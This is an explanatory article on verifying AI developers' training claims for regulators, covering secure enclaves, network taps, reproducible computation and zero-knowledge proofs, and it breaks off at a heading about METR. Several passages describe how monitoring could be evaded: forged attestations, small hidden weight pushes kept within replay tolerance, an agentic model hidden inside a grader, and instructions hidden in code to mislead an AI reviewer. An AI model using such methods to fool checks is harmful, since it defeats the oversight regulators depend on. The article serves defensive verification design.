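A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated computing environment that hides its contents from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory with a key that no other software can read. Outsiders can still find out what is running inside, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The chip signs this hash, called a measurement, and a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip certifies the signature. The signed statement is a remote attestation, and anyone can check it against the manufacturer's public certificate.

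For the developer's claim about tool calls, the check would go like this:

1. The developer and the inspector agree on the source code of a checking program. Each compiles it separately, and they confirm that they get the same hash.
2. The machine starts the program in an enclave, which creates a new pair of encryption keys.
3. The chip signs an attestation that covers the program's hash, the enclave's public key and a random number from the inspector. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old attestation.
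4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one from step 1.
5. The developer encrypts its rollouts so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them in.
6. The program checks the rollouts against the Merkle roots from training, then searches each one for text that the model did not write.
7. The program outputs "pass", "fail" or "error" in a message of fixed length at a fixed time, so that neither the length nor the delay reveals anything. The chip signs the answer together with the roots.
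8. The enclave shuts down and its keys disappear.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The program and the answer | Any private test data from the inspector, such as a list of phrases typical of tool output |
| Inspector | The program and the answer | The rollouts, tasks and scores |
| Machine's owner | File sizes, running time and patterns of memory use | The contents of the rollouts and the test data |

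The measurement has to cover everything that could change what the program does. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI, it stressed settings that the measurement had left out. For example, a setting applied at start-up might control how much of each rollout the checking program reads. If the measurement omitted that setting, someone could change it to zero and still get a genuine attestation, even though the program would read none of the rollouts.

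### A working prototype for finished models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built at Cambridge for testing finished models. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and the code that runs them. The enclave publishes a score, signed together with hashes of the model, the code and the questions. People who later use the model through another enclave can confirm that it is the same one that received the score.

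The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave had limited memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per parameter. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version run on a graphics chip (GPU), so the audit slightly understated what the full model could do.

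The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much in the enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio for the same kind of ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. At the time, those enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

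These overheads hardly matter for searching training records. A million rollouts of 2,000 tokens each come to about eight gigabytes of text, which an ordinary processor can search in minutes. A hash of the weights is enough to tie a test score to a finished model, but rollouts may already have been false when the developer committed to them.

A particular weakness is that the developer's own software labels which words in the rollout log the model wrote. If that software labelled a compiler's error message as the model's writing, the search would not detect the mistake. To catch it, the inspector has to run the model again and check whether it would have written those words.

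Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach in which AI chips sign certificates during training that record which code and data produced the model. The records would be trustworthy from the start, but only for runs on chips with the feature switched on, and the approach would depend entirely on the chips' security.

### How far to trust the chip

In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat commercial enclaves, in some cases well enough to forge attestations. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, responded that their products are not designed to resist these physical attacks. The products are meant mainly to protect a customer's data from other software on the same machine, including software run by a cloud company's administrators.

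That position is reasonable for cloud customers but causes problems for inspections. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre has the physical access that the manufacturers exclude, and could forge an attestation to report a "pass" without running the program. An inspector that hosts the enclave could read the rollouts.

Enclaves can also be attacked without physical access. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and secure start-up technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but flaws in the silicon usually remain until someone replaces the chip. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's signing keys can also produce a valid attestation for any program without having a chip. That risk alone might rule out American enclaves for inspections between the United States and China. It matters less in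 a domestic inspection, because a chip company would have to help a developer deceive their own government.

Several measures reduce these risks. An attestation can include the version of the chip's internal software, so inspectors can reject versions with known flaws. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders study the circuits, although they still can't see everything that happens in the factory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on enclaves from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break all of them to fake a "pass", but could steal the records by breaking any one.

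The fictional developer's best protection is probably a room with two locks, so that neither the developer nor the authority can enter without the other. The authority buys the server at random from ordinary stock. Because the search takes minutes, the two sides only have to guard the machine for a day or so.

### A facility without a chip that both sides trust

Rival governments would probably want something stronger. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system in which each side has to trust only its own computers. The system starts with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable.

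1. Taps on the cables that connect the developer's AI servers to the outside hash the traffic and send the inspector only the signed hashes. A glass splitter gives the developer the same signal, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left.
2. The developer keeps the traffic, with a list that shows which hashes belong to which file or model answer.
3. The inspector later picks hashes at random and sends the choice into a sealed facility on the developer's site, through a link that works in only one direction.
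4. The developer supplies the matching traffic. If it can't, it has failed the check.
5. At least three small clusters receive identical copies. The developer trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last, and their parts come from different suppliers. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and applies the agreed test.
6. The facility releases an answer only if all the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the answer may be just the list of hashes they checked.

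Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculations and a much simpler computer to compare the results. The AI chips never receive the developer's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

The design can still leak a little information. A dishonest cluster can disagree on purpose, and the missing answer gives the inspector one bit. These bits add up just as yes-or-no answers do, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

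Baker and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the two sides secure a single cluster together. The inspector supplies and operates the machines. The developer controls the walls, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much data goes out. This needs less equipment than three clusters, but the developer has to be sure its guards will catch anything the inspector tries to smuggle out.

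Taps are harder to use for training than for a finished model. The text going into and out of a finished model passes through a few cables, but a training run can occupy a whole cluster, and most of its traffic stays inside that cluster. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything from one tap on the fast internal links would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record only a sample of the traffic.

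Far fewer taps could be enough for the fictional developer. The most important cables to tap are those between the servers that run the model and the isolated machines that run its programs, because a compiler's output would normally have to cross those cables to get back to the model. A dishonest developer could avoid these taps by running the compiler on the model's own servers, so inspectors would also need to check what software those servers run.

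Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya asks readers to find its flaws and says the analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped. But much of the equipment already exists. Stock exchanges and telephone companies, for example, use network taps. Cankaya hopes to keep the system's cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%.

### Why the same computation can give different results

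Checks in both the enclave and the sealed facility may require re-running parts of the training and comparing the results with the record. Even an honest developer's results may not match, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. AI chips split sums of thousands of numbers among parallel units, and how they split them depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

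Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this variation is predictable. Trained models gave identical results in repeated runs when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the model's weights, the software, the way the chips shared the work, and the batch size. The only randomness came from certain routines for compressed models, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A major change to Nvidia's software altered the models' internal values by 1–5%.

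Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It matched a 4-billion-parameter model's internal values bit for bit, so an inspector would not need the developer's chips, or have to trust them. Suppose the inspector wants to repeat 300 rollouts of 6,000 tokens each from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. On Cankaya's assumptions, the arithmetic would take one large server processor about six hours. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as long, or roughly two and a half days.

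A developer can also avoid rounding differences altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a language model gave identical outputs on two families of processor because it calculated only with whole numbers. However, the developer would have to build its model that way, and the paper does not compare the model's speed with that of ordinary optimised software.

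These results cover running a model, not training it. Training also calculates gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter, and combines them across many chips. Some common routines for these steps add numbers in whatever order they become available, so results can vary between runs. Repeatable versions exist, but the developer has to choose them before the run. *OVIG* concludes that exact replay is hard to achieve in training systems optimised for speed.

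Reinforcement learning adds more sources of variation. The model picks each token at random according to its calculated probabilities. An inspector who has the recorded random seed can repeat those picks, but if rounding changes a single token, everything after it may change too. A safer method is to feed the recorded text back to the model and check, token by token, whether the seed and the probabilities lead to the recorded choice. A compiler message labelled as the model's output would almost certainly fail this test. Many training systems also generate rollouts with weights that are a few steps old, so the developer has to record which version of the model produced each one.

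Results from outside tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return different pages a month later, and a program that finishes just inside a time limit may miss it on a busier machine. The developer can record what each tool returned and replay it. The replay shows how the model responded to the recorded results, but not whether the tools actually returned them. The fictional developer has an easier task because its model uses no tools, although a few of its grader's tests may still time out in one run and not another.

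### How much cheating a tolerance allows

If exact replay isn't possible, the inspector has to accept results that are close enough. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on small networks of up to about 500,000 parameters. The person training the network saved its weights every 50 steps, and a verifier re-ran ten of these segments at random. For each one, the verifier calculated

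e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here *w* is the set of weights at the start of the segment, *w′* is the set the trainer claims to have reached at the end, and *ŵ* is the set the verifier got by re-running the segment. The error *e* is 0 if *w′* and *ŵ* match, and 1 if the trainer did no work and resubmitted the starting weights.

The verifier set the tolerance by re-running segments of an honest run and multiplying the largest error by ten. For image-recognition networks, whose calculations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

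The verifier caught every run in which the trainer corrupted the data or the gradients throughout. But when the trainer invented a tenth of the run, 31% to 47% of runs passed, mostly because the ten random segments missed the invented part. Nguyen and colleagues did not test records designed to pass re-execution.

Even a tight tolerance can let a developer cheat by making small changes over many segments. Suppose a run has 100 segments, each of which moves the weights by one unit, and the tolerance is 0.05. In every segment, the developer could add a push of just under 0.05 units towards weights it had prepared in a secret agentic run. Every segment would pass, and the pushes would add up to almost 5 units. If the honest movements went in random directions, they would partly cancel out and carry the weights only about √100, or 10, units from the start. The hidden pushes would then have moved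 the model about half as far as the declared training did. Real training is less random, so the hidden pushes would usually be smaller relative to the declared training.

Reinforcement learning may be especially vulnerable because it often uses very low learning rates. The weights move little in each segment, so the same rounding noise produces a larger relative error, and the inspector has to allow a looser tolerance. A dishonest developer also benefits from making its system look noisy while the inspector is setting the tolerance.

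The law could remove this problem by requiring repeatable routines in training runs that are subject to inspection. According to Cankaya, one early set of routines that gave the same results at any batch size made models run about 20% slower, while DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own. If the slowdown in training is similarly small, requiring exact replay is better than arguing over tolerances.

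### What the checking program gives away

Whoever writes the checking program needs to know what the records look like, and the developer reveals even more when it asks for an exception. Suppose its training system inserts a reminder whenever the model's answer gets too long. The program would flag the reminder as text the model did not write, and the developer would have to disclose the technique to get an exception.

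Re-execution creates a bigger problem because the developer's training code becomes part of the check. An inspector who reads that code to approve it learns much of the recipe. Gloria Z leaves open whether a company can keep the code private without making the check meaningless.

The checking program could instead apply the test of code structure that Baker and colleagues proposed:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

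The new weights *Wᵢ₊₁* must equal the old ones plus an update *u* that depends only on the gradients *g* so far. The developer supplies a short update rule, perhaps under 10,000 characters, and the code that scores the model's predictions. The checking program verifies the gradients itself. Without reading the developer's code, the inspector could therefore rule out a program that overwrites the weights.

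The fictional developer's reward code could be checked in a similar way. The checking program would give the model a prompt, pass its answer to the grader and accept only a number back. It would erase the grader's files after each answer so that nothing in them could reach the model later. If this reproduced the recorded answers and scores, the inspector would have good evidence that the model had worked without tools, and nobody would have read the checks that stop the model from cheating.

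An AI model could also read the code instead of the inspector. Cankaya cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which a language model examines private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The developer could try to mislead the model with instructions hidden in the code, so its answer would be weaker evidence than a re-execution.

Baker and colleagues also consider keeping part of the check secret from the developer, to make evasion harder. The developer would then not know what "pass" meant, and a dishonest inspector could use that result to answer a question about the batch size. The developer should therefore refuse a secret program unless someone it trusts has read the code and confirmed that every question is about tool calls.

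## Proving facts about training with zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves and sealed rooms protect a developer's records only if both sides trust some chip, cluster or guard. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it doesn't require that trust. The fictional developer would run the check on its own machines and send the inspector a file. The inspector, a second regulator or a foreign government could then verify the file on an ordinary computer without seeing any rollouts.

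Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than checking it, and nobody can yet produce one for most facts about how a large model was trained.

### What a proof has to guarantee

The developer is the prover, who makes the proof, and the inspector is the verifier, who checks it. Every statement has a public part that both of them know and a private part, called the witness, that only the developer knows. For the developer's rollout log, the public part would be the Merkle root and the rule against tool calls, and the witness would be the rollouts. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the properties that such a proof needs:

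- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts. An honest developer can therefore always clear itself.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept it, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.

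In the warhead comparison, a cheating host had a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. Liang and colleagues calculate a chance of about 1 in 2¹²⁷ for their own system.

Zero knowledge protects only the witness, which is the private input to the proof. The inspector sees the whole public part and learns the answer, so a long series of yes-or-no questions can still reveal a secret. The two sides therefore need to limit the number of questions.

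### Turning a calculation into equations

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, so the developer first has to rewrite its calculation in that form. Suppose a grader runs three tests on a program and gives a reward of 1 only if all three pass. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the test results and r the reward:

tᵢ × (1 − tᵢ) = 0, for each test

r = t₁ × t₂ × t₃

The first equation forces every result to be 0 or 1, and the second calculates the reward. The developer commits to its numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations, without showing which tests passed.

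Most of a neural network consists of multiplication and addition, which fit this form well. For functions that don't, such as exponentials, Liang and colleagues' system uses public tables of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each pair it used appears in the table. The system also replaces fractions with scaled whole numbers. At a scale of 65,536, for example, 0.25 becomes 16,384.

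### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in a language model. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues published in 1992, lets a verifier check the result with far fewer.

Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
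|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, a short formula reproduces each matrix:

A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k

B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, C(1, 1) = 50, the entry in the bottom right corner. The formulas also have values at points outside the matrix, such as C(2, 3), and the protocol makes use of these. If C really is the product, then for every x and y

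C(x, y) = A(x, 0) × B(0, y) + A(x, 1) × B(1, y)

The check goes like this:

1. The inspector picks x = 2 and y = 3 at random. The formula for C gives 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. The developer has to show that the right-hand side is also 100. It sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k) × B(k, 3), which works out as 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The inspector picks k = 4 at random and calculates g(4) = 40 + 72 + 32 = 144.
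5. The inspector obtains A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 from the developer's commitments and checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

If the developer had falsely claimed that the last entry of C was 51, the formula for C would end in 5xy, and step 1 would give 106. The true polynomial adds up to 100, so the developer would have to send a different one, such as 40 + 18k + 8k². This passes step 3, because 40 + 66 = 106, but at k = 4 it gives 240 instead of 144, so the inspector catches the false claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points. In practice the inspector picks from more than 2²⁵⁰ numbers, so the developer has practically no chance of passing with a false polynomial.

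The protocol saves no work on a matrix this small. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, steps 2 to 4 repeat 14 times, and each round halves the number of terms left in the sum. The inspector checks 14 short polynomials instead of doing the ordinary method's multiplications, which would number about 4.4 trillion.

Two changes turn this exchange into a zero-knowledge proof that the developer can send as a file. The values 9 and 16 reveal a little about A and B, so the developer masks such values with random numbers. The developer also replaces the inspector's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, so the inspector doesn't have to be present.

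### Early proofs of training

A proof of training shows that a committed model came from a stated training procedure run on committed data. It has to cover the model's predictions, the backward pass (which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error) and the resulting update.

Garg and colleagues published the first practical version in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that weighs several inputs to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Two systems for image-recognition networks, Kaizen and ZkAudit, followed in 2024. The table gives their costs as Liang and colleagues report them.

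| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment | 30 seconds | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step | 0.13 seconds | 1.63 MB |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per training step | 0.006 seconds | 9 kB |

Kaizen's proofs are small and quick to check, but generating them takes about 15 minutes per training step, so proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Xiaomi's larger model has about 100,000 times as many parameters as Kaizen's network. Proving several steps at once on more machines could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

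ZkAudit separated the proof of training from later questions about it. The trainer first commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Later, an auditor can ask a question about them, such as whether the data included a certain copyrighted image, and the trainer proves the answer. This suits a regulator that learns what to ask only after the model is on sale.

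### When the training procedure is the secret

Most proofs of training hide the data and the weights but make the training algorithm public. The verifier has to know which equations the hidden numbers must satisfy, and those equations contain the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the learning rate. This works well for a hospital that wants to prove it trained a standard model on private patient records, but an AI developer would be publishing its recipe. For reinforcement learning, the public part would also include the reward code, one of the most valuable items in the recipe.

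In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose keeping the training specification private. A public program can check training against any procedure written in a fixed format. The developer describes its procedure in that format, including the operations in each layer, their dimensions, the numerical precision, the batch size and the random seeds. The inspector receives only a hash of this description, while the checking program reads the full description as part of the witness.

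Some information still gets out. Peigné and colleagues expect that an inspector could infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. Any limit the developer promises to respect, such as a maximum number of operations, also has to be public. The checking program supports only built-in operations, so a developer that had invented a new kind of operation would have to ask for it to be added, which would reveal that it exists.

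A proof that the developer followed its secret procedure doesn't help the inspector if that procedure could have been agentic reinforcement learning. The developer therefore also has to prove a public claim about the secret description. Peigné and colleagues allow for such claims, including one that a run contained no reinforcement learning. The fictional developer did use reinforcement learning, on single answers, so it would need a narrower claim, for example that nothing in the procedure adds text to an episode after the model has begun its answer.

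### What a proof about the finished model can show

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving a training run by leaving the run out. Their system, which they published in October 2026, proves how well a finished checkpoint performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the checkpoint.
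3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the committed model on those texts and proves the result.

Since the commitment comes before the texts, the developer can't tune the model to them. The weights stay hidden, but the architecture is public.

For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times by adding up separate times for the main operations. They measured these on artificial numbers with the right dimensions and estimated some of them from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof for a real model could take longer.

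The work of proving doesn't grow with the length of the training run, because the proof covers none of the training. For the same reason, it can't settle the fictional developer's claim. Two training methods that produced the same weights would have the same proof, and even a model that predicts tool output very well may have learned to do so by imitation.

The system could still help an inspector decide where to look. It can prove that a checkpoint predicts chosen texts better than an earlier committed checkpoint. An inspector could therefore find the training stage in which the assistant got better at predicting transcripts of agents at work, without receiving any weights. Such improvements can be large, as in published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, where extra training on biomedical text reduced prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the assistant's improvement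 came during a stage that the developer had declared as single-answer reinforcement learning, the inspector would have good reason to open that stage's rollouts first.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the text. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model's weights and then proves that those weights produced each reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

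The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
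| Checking time | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Commitment to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million requests or so |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

FlashProve takes an average of about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens of output from this model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Researchers had proved the model's output only once before, and the same number of tokens took 14.3 hours. Part of the gain comes from doing work only for the active parameters. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds that the system reaches its full speed by proving 24 requests together after the model has answered them, and slows to about 17 tokens a second for a single request.

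Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Requests are limited to 1,024 tokens, and the team tested a version of Maverick compressed to four bits per parameter. The security guarantees have computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the proving program. A mistake in it could not make a false statement pass a correct verifier, but it might leak information about the weights.

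An error in the verifier would be worse for an inspection. If a researcher found one a year later, every earlier "pass" would be in doubt, and an inspector who held only the proofs would have no records to re-examine. The developer should therefore have to keep the committed records even after proving something about them.

### From inference to training

Any search through the rollout log relies on the developer's own software to label the words the model wrote. A system like FlashProve could fix this weakness because reinforcement learning begins with inference, when the model writes the rollouts that the developer then scores. A proof that the committed model produced every word after the prompt would expose a mislabelled compiler message.

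The computation would be manageable for a sample of rollouts. If the length limit rose and the speed stayed the same, one chip could prove 300 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each from a model of Maverick's size in about an hour and a half. At that rate, a full log of a million rollouts would take 210 chips about a day. But the weights change at every training step, and each version needs its own commitment. At 39 minutes each, the commitments for 450 steps would take one machine about 12 days.

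Proving the updates would be much harder. The backward pass needs roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, and the optimizer adds more. Proving inference costs 70 to 95 times as much as the inference itself. If the same ratio held for training, which is optimistic, Xiaomi's $2.6 million of reinforcement learning would cost about $180 million to $250 million to prove. Baker and colleagues estimated a factor of about 500,000, according to Peigné and colleagues. Any practical design therefore has to prove only a sample of the training.

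Inference proofs will probably mature first, partly because developers have their own uses for them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that they help a developer protect its models against insiders and tampering. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that inference-only checks could support a pause on all training, while checks on training would let some training continue but are arguably more demanding. The fictional law allows most kinds of training, so it needs checks on training.

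### A design for proving pretraining

Peigné and colleagues have described how sampled proofs of training might work for a very large model. They combine the private specification with evidence from the network and with commitments that the developer makes during the run:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its specification, its dataset and the starting weights.
2. The inspector picks training examples at random. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification, which shows that the specification describes a procedure its machines really can run.
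3. During training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A network tap that belongs to the inspector separately hashes the traffic between servers.
4. The inspector picks a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in that result.
5. The developer loads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the calculation, and proves that the chosen entries agree with the specification and the published roots. If the result crossed the network, it must also agree with the tap's hashes.
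6. Each proof also updates running totals, such as the number of operations so far, and fails if a total exceeds the declared limit.

Without the tap, all the evidence would come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set of commitments for a calculation that never took place.

The inspector would open 4,605 entries of each result. By the formula for sampling rollouts, this check would miss an error that affects 1% of the entries about once in 10²⁰ tries. But if the developer altered only one entry in 10,000, a single check would catch it only about 37% of the time.

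The proofs cover the arithmetic that the chips performed, including the rounding. Earlier systems converted the model to scaled whole numbers and so proved a slightly different calculation. In the new design, the checking program splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits and confirms that the chip rounded correctly, which takes about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition. Sumcheck would take less computation, but it rejects honestly computed results when rounding depends on the order of addition, so the program recalculates the sampled entries one by one.

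#### The cost estimate

For a 405-billion-parameter model with a training budget of $100 million, Peigné and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2% to 10%. Most of this, between 1.6% and 8.2%, comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, a range based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Hashing the intermediate results adds perhaps 0.5% to 1.5%. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster training a model this large.

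The estimate applies to one way of dividing a model among chips. Another common method, which splits individual matrix calculations between the chips in a server, currently loses 64% to 89% of its communication bandwidth if the results have to be repeatable.

The percentages also leave out the work of producing the proofs. By the paper's figures, proving one step through every layer involves about 2.6 × 10¹³ equations and would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly ten million chip-hours in such a run. Inspectors could therefore demand proofs of a few complete steps and many smaller checks, but could not routinely demand full proofs of thousands of steps.

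#### What remains unsolved

Peigné and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would mean the middle of 2029. They compare this with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. Their schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems, and they consider three of them critical:

- **The backward pass.** Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The target is a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) of at least a million parameters, whose gradients match the chip's results bit for bit. Kaizen's network was larger, but it used whole-number arithmetic. If there is a fundamental obstacle here, the whole protocol will need a new design.
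- **Repeatable attention.** The attention mechanism relates each token to the others. Making its backward pass repeatable currently slows that part of the calculation by 23% to 82%, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. The goal is less than 5%.
- **Matching network traffic to calculations.** The software that moves data between chips has no stable public format, so an inspector can't yet tell which bytes on a cable belong to which numbers in the model.

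Hardware faults add another difficulty. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would contain between about 100 and 1,000 random errors that the hardware doesn't detect. A dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors.

Tolerating small differences could reduce the computation needed for the proofs. In 2025 Bitan, Goldwasser and colleagues published a version of sumcheck for approximate calculations that accepts results within a limited error. Peigné and colleagues think an algebraic method of this kind could cut the largest part of the proving computation by a factor of 10 to 100. For this to work, the commitments would have to remain secure when the values are only approximate, and the permitted error would have to be small enough to distinguish rounding from cheating. A loose tolerance would be as easy to exploit here as in re-execution, so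 exact arithmetic seems worth considerable extra computation.

The 36-month estimate looks optimistic to us, because the backward pass has not yet been proved even at a tiny fraction of the intended size. The first version would also cover only pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models, including Maverick, use only a fraction of theirs. Reinforcement learning is one of the 13 open problems.

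### Proving the claim about tool calls

The fictional developer would need a proof of four facts about every rewarded episode:

1. The prompt was on the task list that the developer committed to before the run.
2. The committed version of the model, using the committed random seed, produced every token after the prompt.
3. The committed grader calculated the score from that answer and the task's tests, with no other input.
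4. The next update to the weights used exactly the recorded episodes and scores.

The first is easy because it only requires a path through a Merkle tree. FlashProve suggests that the second is achievable for short answers.

The third is necessary because a developer could hide agentic training inside the grader. The model would write one answer, a second copy would continue the task with tools, and the first answer would get a reward if the second copy succeeded. The rollout log would contain no tool calls. Requiring the grader to use only the answer and the tests rules this out, unless the second copy is hidden in the grader's code. To rule that out too, a person would have to read the code once, or the developer would have to prove that the code is smaller than a public limit too small to fit a model.

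Proving that a grader ran correctly can be slow when the grader runs programs. Suppose a prover handles a million processor instructions a second, and one set of tests takes ten billion. Proving the grading of one answer would then take nearly three hours, and a sample of 300 answers would take one machine about five weeks. Peigné and colleagues still recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks that have fixed scoring rules, because other kinds of reinforcement learning often use a second trained model as the grader. The developer would then have to prove how it trained that model too.

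Nobody can yet prove the fourth fact for a language model of useful size. Without that proof, the developer could show the inspector a million clean rollouts and train on different ones. The inspector would have to re-execute some of the updates in an enclave or a sealed facility instead.

For now, a mixed approach makes more sense. An enclave can search the entire log in minutes, and an inference proof could confirm a few hundred rollouts for an inspector who doesn't trust the enclave's chip. A domestic regulator that trusts the chip has little reason to use zero-knowledge proofs. They would be more useful between rival governments, which may not accept each other's hardware.

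### Runs that leave nothing to prove

A proof can only cover records that the developer has committed to. The developer could break the law on other machines even if every proof about the declared run were sound, so the inspector would still need an account of the developer's other chip-hours.

Even a perfect proof of training would confirm only that the developer trained the assistant on an exact set of fine-tuning examples, and wouldn't expose a hidden model that had written some of them.

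Inference proofs could narrow this gap. The law could require the developer to prove which committed model produced each machine-written example and to provide evidence of how it trained that model. Examples from another company's model would need a proof from that company. The developer could still present the hidden model's output as human writing, for which no such proof exists. The inspector would have to check those examples by asking who wrote them and comparing the answers with contracts and payment records.

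## Deciding what the inspector may publish

By the end of an inspection, the inspectors know part of the fictional developer's recipe, and they must write a report that the public, regulators and rival companies may all read. Contracts, locked rooms and bans on later jobs restrain a handful of inspectors, but they can't restrain everyone who reads a published report, and publication can't be undone. But if the report leaves out every sensitive fact, readers may have no reason to believe it.

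METR faced this problem in the autumn of 2026, when it assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The assessment was voluntary and did not check whether the company had broken a rule, but METR saw the kind of information that a training recipe contains and then had to publish.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

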